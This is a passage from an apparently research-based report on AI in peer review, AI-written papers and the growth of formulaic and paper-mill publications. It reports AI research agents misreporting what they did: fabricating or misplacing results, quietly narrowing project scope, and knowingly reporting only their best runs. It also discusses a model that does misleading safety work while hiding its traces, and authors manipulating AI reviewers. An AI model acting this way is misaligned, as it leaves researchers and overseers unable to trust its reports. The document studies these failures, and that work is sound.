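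In individual cases, AI systems have found errors that experts missed. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough, a way of building short proofs of correct computation from a standard security assumption. A Google Gemini model found a fatal flaw. The preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction achieved it only statistically, which allows rare exceptions. Ordinary prompts had tended to produce superficial reviews of complex proofs. The successful method told the model to write a review, check its own objections for mistakes, and refine them. In another case, an Anthropic model found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

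These are successes that researchers chose to report, so they don't establish a rate of detection or of false alarms. False alarms matter because someone has to check them. Suppose one submission in ten has a fatal flaw, and an AI reviewer reports a flaw in 80% of those papers and wrongly reports one in 20% of the rest. Only about 31% of the papers it flags would be fatally flawed. The reviewer would still be useful if an expert could check each reported flaw in minutes, as is often possible with a gap in a proof. It would be much less useful if it reported that a sleep trial may have recruited the wrong volunteers, which is harder to check.

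### The case against

An AI reviewer that finds errors in honest papers may still be fooled by papers written to look sound. *BadScientist* (2025) tested this by having one AI agent write papers and another review them. Given a topic, the writing agent produced a complete manuscript with fabricated results, using several strategies to make it look convincing. The reviewing agent used three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1), with scores calibrated against ICLR 2025 data so that a passing score meant roughly what it did at the conference. Many fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance. The AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it an accepting score.

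Editors could address the second finding by reading the concerns and ignoring the score. The first is harder to fix, because a coherent fabrication gives a human or an AI reviewer little to catch. The experiment did not test human reviewers on the same papers, and they might have done no better. Newer models may also do better than those of 2025. The experiment's clearest lesson is that if AI agents write the papers and AI reviewers decide on them, a literature could fill with interesting, false results without anyone having run an experiment.

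AI reviewers also respond to features unrelated to the research. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered real ICLR 2025 submissions in controlled ways and gave them to two AI reviewers. The reviewers favoured papers that appeared to come from prestigious institutions, marked down cautious wording, and gave way when authors replied confidently without new evidence. The paper also describes how authors can manipulate AI reviewers into giving better scores.

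Human reviewers also favour prestige, as Smith and Inoua showed. The penalty for caution may do more damage than the preference for prestige when many results are uncertain. An author who writes that evening walks "may add a few minutes of sleep" would score lower than one who announces a cure for insomnia, although the cautious claim is more likely to be true. Authors who learn that an AI reviewer rewards confidence can have a language model rewrite their manuscript in that style without changing the study.

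The test of nine AI judges showed that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of AI reviewers gives far fewer independent opinions than it has members. In 2014, NeurIPS gave each human reviewer at most five papers, so one person's blind spot could affect only those papers, whereas a blind spot in the AAAI system would have affected the reviews of all 22,977 papers.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers must make errors, they should make different ones, because consistent errors would always exclude the same kind of paper. A good paper with a 50% chance at each conference has an 88% chance of getting into at least one of three. If all three relied on the same AI reviewer and it misjudged the paper, resubmitting would not help. But inconsistency also helps weak papers. In 2014, each committee accepted about 18% of the papers that the other had rejected. At those odds, a paper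 submitted to three conferences would have about a 45% chance of getting into at least one. Resubmitting takes less effort when a language model can revise the paper overnight, so the benefit of consistent reviewing grows as plausible papers become more abundant, provided that the AI reviewer is right.

### AI reviewers and importance

AI reviewers have so far been worse at recognising important papers than at finding errors. Respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI reviews had trouble telling serious issues from minor ones. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared human review scores with several AI methods on 126 papers, of which 13 later became highly cited. The ten papers that human reviewers scored highest included five of the 13. The best AI method, a Swiss-style tournament, found four, the other AI methods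 found one or two, and a random choice would have found one on average. With only 13 papers to find, the difference between five and four means nothing, but the weaker methods did hardly better than chance.

Training can improve an AI reviewer's predictions. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trained one to match long-term impact and tested it on 2,365 papers that machine-learning conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Human reviewers had rejected 211 papers that later received at least 29 citations. The AI reviewer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with later impact, compared with the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence found for human scores on rejected papers, though the two figures come from different papers and methods. Citation totals also favour older papers, and the language model's training data may have included information about the famous ones, so the advantage on new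 submissions could be much smaller.

An AI reviewer like this could help an editor find the few useful papers among thousands of sound but trivial ones. But it could make matters worse where many results are false. Failed findings keep attracting citations, so a reviewer trained on citations would learn to favour exciting claims whether or not they were true.

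## Tests of research papers written by AI

Peer reviewers usually judge only the finished manuscript, and a language model can write one that looks competent regardless of what happened in the experiments. Researchers have tested AI-written papers by sending them through ordinary peer review, by checking the code and logs behind them, and by asking scientists to grade AI work on the scientists' own unpublished questions. The papers have done much better with reviewers than with people who could see the underlying work.

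### How an automated system produces a paper

The best-documented automated research system is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system, a program that calls existing language models in a fixed order. It works only on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer.

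A person gives the system a broad topic, and a language model proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiments. The system then searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that resemble existing work too closely. This filter does not show that the remaining questions are worth asking. Different models may also propose similar questions. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science.

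A model then writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair the code. If it runs, one model draws graphs and another checks them for faults such as unclear labels. The system develops many versions of the experiment in parallel. It starts with a rough prototype, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising version, and the next stage builds on it.

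To write the paper, a model fills in a blank conference template section by section, using the notes and graphs from the experiments. It searches for papers to cite in 20 rounds. The system then generates five reviews of its own paper and a decision based on them. In tests on past submissions, this automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another. But it was much more lenient, and would have accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected.

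### The workshop submission

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. The team chose the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the first account of the experiment, the successful paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions. It tested a way of making a neural network generalise better by keeping its internal representations consistent over a sequence, and it reported a negative result. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

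The workshop's peer review was an easy test to pass. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, said that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. The team's own reviewers thought one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. People also chose which papers to submit, so the result reflects the system's better papers rather than its typical ones.

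The system's speed is more striking than the quality of its papers. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, told Scientific American that producing a paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140. Reviewing a paper takes longer, 16 hours by Lewandowsky and Oberauer's estimate, and requires scarce experts.

### Checking the code and logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tested what such systems do before they write anything. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data, in which a system must work out the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. They gave the task to the second version of The AI Scientist and to another system, Agent Laboratory, and recorded each step.

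Neither system used the test data, the examples held back for the final measurement, while training its models. But both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data they had been given, and left this out of the paper, so a reader would think the results came from the original data.

When choosing what to report, both systems also favoured experiments that scored well on the test data. This is a form of p-hacking that results from the systems' design, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a system tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and chance makes each measured score vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, and a reader who sees only that experiment will mistake the 1.9 points for an improvement.

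Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect such problems. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

A larger audit, *FabScore* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, counted how often the code supports the numbers in 144 AI-written papers. An AI coding agent extracted each numerical result, compared it with the code, and reran the experiment where necessary. The papers came from The AI Scientist, two other automated systems called MLR-Agent and FARS, and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. Human experts checked a sample of 144 problems that the agent found and confirmed 142.

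| Source of the papers | Papers | Results verified | Results that could not be checked | Results "fabricated" | Papers with at least one "fabrication" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81% |
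| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10% |

The agent verified half of the 6,978 results, could not check 29%, and classed 21% as fabricated. Chen and colleagues use "fabricated" for any mismatch between a paper and its code, data or results, so the word covers programming mistakes as well as invention. Some results were plainly invented. One program set a success rate of 0.85, added random noise and produced the 85.5% that the paper reported as an experimental result. The most common mismatches were in experimental procedure, and 45% of those involved values that a program had simulated or fixed in advance.

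Acceptance was weak evidence that a paper's results were real. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers had at least one mismatch, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 14% of the fabricated results. They mostly noticed contradictions within the text and seldom compared it with the code.

FARS, the newest of the systems, had by far the fewest mismatches, which suggests that better models and designs can remove most of them. But the audit checked only whether papers matched their own code. A paper can pass with a badly designed experiment, an unlucky sample or an unimportant question. Chen and colleagues also did not estimate how many mismatches their agent missed.

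### Real numbers in the wrong place

A paper can conflict with its records even when none of its data are invented. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. The scientists also listed conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects with no time limit, and a language model graded the results against these conditions.

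None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Many described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents often checked their work too leniently or quietly reduced the scope of the project. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had an Anthropic model regrade 30 of the 135 papers. The Anthropic model ranked the agents' developers in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The ranking is therefore easier to trust than the failure rate.

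Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined the failures more closely. The original judge had found that code and paper disagreed in 52% of the relevant checks, but it rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

To find out where unsupported numbers came from, people traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. After they excluded settings and other non-results, 211 remained, of which 53 lacked proper support. Six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files altogether. The other 47 were real values that the papers attached to the wrong thing. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, another presented the baseline's score as the new method's, and a third reported a program's running time of 1.57 seconds as a measure of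 quantum computing overhead. The sample deliberately included many well-supported numbers. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

An automated check that only looks for each number somewhere in the agent's files is nearly useless, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also tests whether the words around a number match the label on the stored result. People agreed with its verdict on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also well supported, so a failure to verify a number is weak evidence that it is wrong. The same caution applies to the 29% of results that FabScore could not check.

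Even a paper with accurate numbers can claim more than they support. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) gave AI writing systems the results of finished studies, and two people then checked five of the resulting papers by hand. They found one wrong number out of 618, but five sentences, across four of the papers, that drew conclusions broader than the evidence. One paper stated that mislabelled training data "hurts simple classifiers", although the study had tested only one. A system could likewise report every figure from the evening walk trial correctly and then conclude that exercise cures insomnia. The audit was small, and the developers of one of the systems ran it, but it shows that checking the numbers alone is not enough.

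### Theories written after the results

An author can also make a result look more credible by adding a theory that seems to have predicted it. The finance researchers Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov demonstrated this in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025). They searched accounting data for more than 30,000 possible signals that might predict stock returns and kept 96 that passed demanding statistical tests. Language models then wrote several complete papers about each signal, each with its own theory of why the signal worked and supporting citations, some of them to papers that do not exist. Penn State, Velikov's university, reported that the process produced nearly 400 papers in roughly 12 hours.

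Researchers call this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". If a model can write three different theories for one result, the result is not evidence for one over another, and the theory is no reason to believe the result more. But readers who think the theory came first will start with a higher prior. With the power and false-positive rate of the earlier examples, one positive result raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 94%. If the claim came from a broad search in which 5% of candidates were real, the same result raises it only to 46%. Stricter statistical tests, like those Novy-Marx and Velikov used, narrow the gap, but an author in a hurry could skip them and still offer a persuasive theory.

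The same method works on public health data. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that producing a plausible new paper now takes 30 minutes and doesn't require a person to choose the hypothesis or interpret the results. They argue that paper mills already exploit large open datasets, such as the UK Biobank and a US national health survey, by working through possible combinations of variables.

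A dataset with 100 habits and 50 diseases has 5,000 possible pairs. If none of the pairs were linked, about 250 would reach significance by chance. At 30 minutes a paper, one AI agent could write up all 250 in a little over five days. The data would be real, the analysis would rerun without errors, and every paper's main finding would be false. Checks like FabScore's would pass these papers because the number in each one does come from its code. To judge the findings, a reader would need to know how many pairs the agent had tried. Barnett and Spick show how little effort such papers take, but their demonstration cannot show how many people are writing them.

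### Open research questions

Some tests check whether AI agents can both answer a question that matters to researchers and write a paper about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Those researchers, who had spent far longer on the questions than any reviewer could, then graded the results.

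The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both papers. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge an answer too harshly when it differs from their own. But they could recognise when a well-built experiment did not address the question, which may be much harder for reviewers who see only the manuscript.

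Reporting only the best of many results can make a small gain look large. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection or didn't mention it at all. The agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. After the evaluators removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

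Newer models may do better on tests like these. Until they do, a polished AI paper on an open question is good evidence that the engineering works, but only weak evidence that the paper has answered the question.

### Research on AI safety

These results matter particularly for AI safety because developers hope to hand much of the field's research to AI systems. If AI agents speed up the research that makes models more capable, human safety researchers working at their old speed could fall behind on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. But an unreliable safety finding could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

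The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that much depends on whether people can evaluate the work. Some of it is easy to check. If an agent claims that a new method makes a model refuse more harmful requests, another team can rerun the test. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers can repeat an experiment or vary its conditions. Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate this empirical work about as well as research in other sciences.

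He is more worried about conceptual research, such as an argument that a training method will still work on a future model that can deceive its developers. Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment, and experts disagree about which arguments are good. An AI system trained to produce arguments that its evaluators like could learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Bisht and colleagues describe a similar range across the sciences, where a computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but making a new material can take months and the result still needs interpretation.

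The audits fit this distinction, but evaluators caught inflated scores and misplaced numbers only when they had the code and logs and took the time to use them. Empirical safety research is easy to check in principle, but errors could still accumulate if developers read only the AI's summary.

Carlsmith also considers a model that deliberately does misleading safety work while appearing to do its best. The audits are less reassuring about such a model, because most of the errors they caught look careless and left obvious traces in the files, such as a log that contradicted the paper. A model trying to mislead its evaluators would have reason to make the log and the paper agree.

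Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. AI systems could automate empirical research first, and the results could improve the tools for checking conceptual research. Those tools might include better ways for people to use AI to judge work, and methods for reading a model's internal processes. Researchers could also use questions with known answers to test how well people judge difficult arguments. They could examine how a system works as well as what it produces, and give its arguments more weight if it has been honest wherever they could check.

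That last step assumes that a system that is reliable where people check is also reliable where they don't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found mixed evidence on a much simpler version of this question. The judge of the 135 papers checked only a few prominent numbers in each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually got those right. But the stricter program, which also checked the rest, could certify only 14% of its numbers overall, about the same as for agents that had failed the integrity check every time. They treat this as a hypothesis, since some of the uncertified numbers proved correct when a person traced them. GPT-6 Astra did well on both measures, with 76% of its numbers certified.

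## What counts of papers, citations and reviews show

Tests of AI systems show what kinds of paper they can write, but not how many such papers reach journals. Researchers have tried to find out by counting submissions, rejections, near-identical studies, citations and invented references. Most of these counts measure only volume. A few give evidence, usually indirect, about whether papers are trivial or false, and several depend on a guess about which texts a language model wrote.

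### Submissions

The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions took about eight years to double the first time but only about two years the second time. If the earlier growth rate had continued, about 24,700 papers would have arrived in September 2026. A new cap on each author's submissions took effect in October. The total still rose that month to a record 42,152, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but one month is too short to judge the cap's effect.

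Boboris writes that open repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author, the kind of growth that brings no extra reviewers.

Publishers also reported growth in 2025, according to *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, RELX's *Corporate Responsibility* (RELX owns Elsevier) and Research Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*.

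| Publisher | Submissions in 2025 | Growth in submissions | Articles published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 3.1 million | over 30% | 539,000 |
| Elsevier | not given | over 20% | over 795,000 (up 10%) |
| MDPI | over 669,000 | 12% | 261,576 |

Submission counts overstate the number of papers, because a manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts four times. If authors now resubmit more readily, submissions can rise without additional research. The number of published articles is a better guide to what readers face. Elsevier's published articles grew about half as fast as its submissions, so its journals probably rejected a larger share, although some of the extra manuscripts may still have been under review at the end of the year.

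These totals measure only volume, so they do not show whether the extra papers are sound or interesting. They also do not separate papers written with AI from the rest, although Boboris names AI tools as one cause of arXiv's growth.

### Authors who adopt language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much more authors write once they start using LLMs. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law). To detect AI writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They then scored later abstracts for the model's word pattern, and counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint whose abstract scored above a threshold.

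Adopters of language models increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted them. The team also used names and institutions as a rough guide to who was writing in a second language. The gain was smallest, at 24%, among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and largest, at 89%, among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This fits the idea that language models save the most time for people who find writing in English hardest.

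The method may exaggerate the gain. It can identify an adopter only when she posts a paper, so the adoption date always falls in a month when she was productive. Prolific authors also have more chances to be identified as adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. They also exclude core AI research so that the boom in that field does not inflate the result.

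Even if the estimate is right, it cannot explain all of arXiv's recent growth. If no arXiv author had used a language model in September 2024 and all of them were using one two years later, a 36% gain on top of the earlier trend would have raised monthly submissions by about 64%, but they rose by 96%. The rest may come from newer models that can run analyses as well as write them up, or from an influx of new authors.

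Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing still indicates a good paper. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which is based on sentence and word length, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference.

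This is good evidence that readers have lost a stand-in for quality, but weaker evidence about what is wrong with the papers, since reviewers reject work for being dull as well as for being mistaken.

### One journal's submissions and reviews

A journal's records include editors' and reviewers' judgments of papers, which preprint servers lack. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, audited the journal's records. They analysed all 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. The pandemic had raised submissions by 20%.

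To detect AI writing, they ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0% (fully human) to 100% (fully AI-generated). An independent evaluation they cite found that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts. Nearly all the abstracts they scored from the two years before ChatGPT came out as human. After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, and submissions with more of it account for nearly all the growth.

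| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Editors handled about 32 manuscripts from the last group for every one they thought worth revising, compared with about eight from the first. They probably did not know which manuscripts were AI-written. The screening still worked, but it took more volunteer labour, and the journal raised its number of deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Most of the articles it has published still score below 15%.

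A rejection at the first screen is mainly a judgement about fit and importance, so the audit comes closer to measuring triviality than falsehood. It also does not show that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more, but a within-author comparison uses less of the data and could miss a real effect.

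In their audit, Gartenberg and colleagues used the same Flesch formula as Kusumegi and colleagues and also found that AI-assisted abstracts scored as harder to read. They call this a decline in writing quality, but Kusumegi and colleagues call it an increase in complexity, which used to be associated with success in peer review. The formula counts syllables and words, so neither team's result shows whether an abstract was clear to a specialist.

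Both tools and incentives seem to matter. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how many papers they publish in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified schools that published much more in those journals after the list appeared in 2005, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools each submitted about one extra paper a year to *Organization Science* relative to their matches, and the increase came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The effect was smaller and less certain when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

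By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI writing too. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data. If the wording reflects what reviewers paid attention to, those who use more AI writing are less likely to notice a biased sample or an omitted measure. Reviews with more AI writing had no detectable effect on editors' decisions, perhaps because editors discounted them.

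The share may be higher elsewhere. Pangram's makers estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-written. A company that sells a detector benefits from a high figure, though the detector's low error rate in the independent evaluation makes a large overestimate less likely. The more serious uncertainty is whether AI also judged the papers, because a reviewer who reads a paper carefully and has a model turn her notes into paragraphs may get the same score as one who pastes in the manuscript and submits the output.

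An AI-text detector may also flag the manuscript of a sound trial because the sleep researcher had a model correct her English, but it won't flag the manuscript of a researcher who has an agent try 200 analyses and then describes the best one in his own words.

### Research that uses AI methods

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, counts papers that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images of cells, but not papers for which a chatbot only wrote the text. It covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics. A language model trained to recognise AI research identified 310,957 such papers (0.75%) from their titles and abstracts. Its labels matched those of human experts well,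 but it misses methods that the title and abstract don't mention.

Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led a research project 1.37 years sooner. Selection probably explains some of these differences, since well-funded and ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

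To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller than equal-sized batches of non-AI papers. The AI papers clustered in topics where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact were almost unrelated to how much AI research it attracted.

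The 4.63% is the difference in range between two groups of papers, not the amount by which science as a whole has narrowed. A slightly narrower range among fewer than 1% of papers would hardly change the overall range.

Still, this is some of the best large-scale evidence of a drift towards incremental work. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI study. Some of the papers that shared an AI citation but did not cite one another were also very close together in the 768-dimensional space, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign of overlapping research. Overlapping studies can serve as replications, but not when they analyse the same dataset.

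### Formulaic papers from public datasets

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle and takes laboratory samples from them. Anyone can download the data, and the latest survey has more than 700 variables. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* says that respected public data give a paper instant credibility, without the risk of faking images or measurements. According to Barnett and Spick, paper mills already mine NHANES, among other datasets, for links between variables.

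In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that link a single variable to a disease. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the most studied disease, with 28 papers that each reported a different test as significant. No team corrected for the other teams' tests. Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the 28 results as one set and applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 13 of them were still significant.

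The 15 links that did not survive the correction are not necessarily false. For example, physical activity appears in the list twice, and the link in a 2022 paper survived while the one in a 2024 paper, with a p-value of 0.032, did not. But the correction counts only the 28 tests that authors published. If they tried hundreds of variables and published only the significant results, more than 15 of the links may be due to chance.

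Many authors also analysed only some of the available years of data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out usable data. Two of these studied the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to drop a year, but choosing years because they give a significant result is p-hacking, and a reader cannot tell which happened.

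This is the most direct evidence of false findings among the counts so far, though it doesn't show what share of findings are false. It is also evidence of trivial ones, since a small link between one variable and a disease with many causes rarely helps a doctor.

The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues did not try to detect AI writing in the papers, and inferred its role from the timing and the formulaic design. The number of papers had already tripled between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Software that automatically downloads and analyses NHANES data also predates ChatGPT. Authors with a main affiliation in China wrote 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, compared with two of the 25 before, so local publishing incentives or a few organised groups may also have driven the growth.

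Some published papers repeat the same analysis. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) counts a paper as redundant if another paper links the same variable to the same outcome in the same national survey, allowing for small differences such as the years or the age range. Among 3,465 papers that used NHANES, a US health survey, and covered a list of common variables and diseases, 411 were redundant. Those 411 papers addressed 156 questions, so 255 of them were additional papers on a question already covered in the set.

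Redundant NHANES papers rose 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Six papers published within a year paired the same diet and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease. Journals often missed duplicates of their own papers, and on 29 occasions *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a paper on a pairing it had already covered.

To see whether a language model could produce such duplicates undetected, the team had models rewrite three published studies and changed the numbers to imitate a slightly different sample. Each rewrite took about two hours. When the texts were run through a leading plagiarism checker, no single source matched more than 5% of any of them, a level editors normally ignore. Plagiarism checks would therefore miss duplicates made this way. The experiment doesn't show that the 411 papers were made this way, and the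 team did not test them for AI writing. Some authors submitted within weeks of one another and may not have known about the other papers.

Redundancy is the clearest measure of triviality among these counts, because repeating an analysis on the same data adds almost nothing even if the result is true. Repetition can also help a false claim become accepted. Three NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and food security, which affect both. Maupin and colleagues counted 30 citations to the three simple papers and two to the careful one, so readers who count papers or citations will side with the weaker analysis.

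Other datasets can be used in the same way. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises similar concerns, including about papers that extract published estimates of the global burden of disease and present them as new research. Maupin and colleagues name the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug side-effect reports as another resource that AI could help authors exploit, although their count covers only NHANES.

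The side-effect database suits formulaic papers particularly well. An author can take any drug and any symptom and test whether reports about the drug mention the symptom unusually often. With so many pairs to try, some links will look significant by chance. The database also records only suspected side effects, which may be caused by the illness rather than the drug. People who take a sleeping pill, for example, will often report tiredness because they slept badly. A surge of such papers would be more worrying than repeated NHANES studies, since a false warning may persuade a patient to stop taking a drug that works.

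### Paper mills and invented references

Formulaic papers may come from individuals in a hurry or from paper mills, and often no one can tell which. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, found that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubled about every 1.5 years, while the whole literature took about 15 years to double. At those rates, suspected mill output would quadruple in three years while the literature grew by 15%.

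The gap is so large that errors in the method are unlikely to remove it. But the number of suspected paper-mill products depends on how hard volunteers look for them, so some of the growth could come from better detection. The count measures fraud and isn't evidence about AI, since mills were flourishing before language models could write a paper.

Scancar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had retracted as paper mill products, then used it to screen about 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged nearly 10% of them. It flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of known mill papers, so it may also flag honest papers written in a formulaic style.

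Many of the flags may be false alarms, as with the flaws that AI reviewers report. Suppose a tool catches 90% of mill papers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it flags 10% of the literature, only about 6% comes from mills, and nearly half of the flagged papers are honest. The tool is useful for deciding which papers to investigate and for tracking change over time, but not for judging any one paper.

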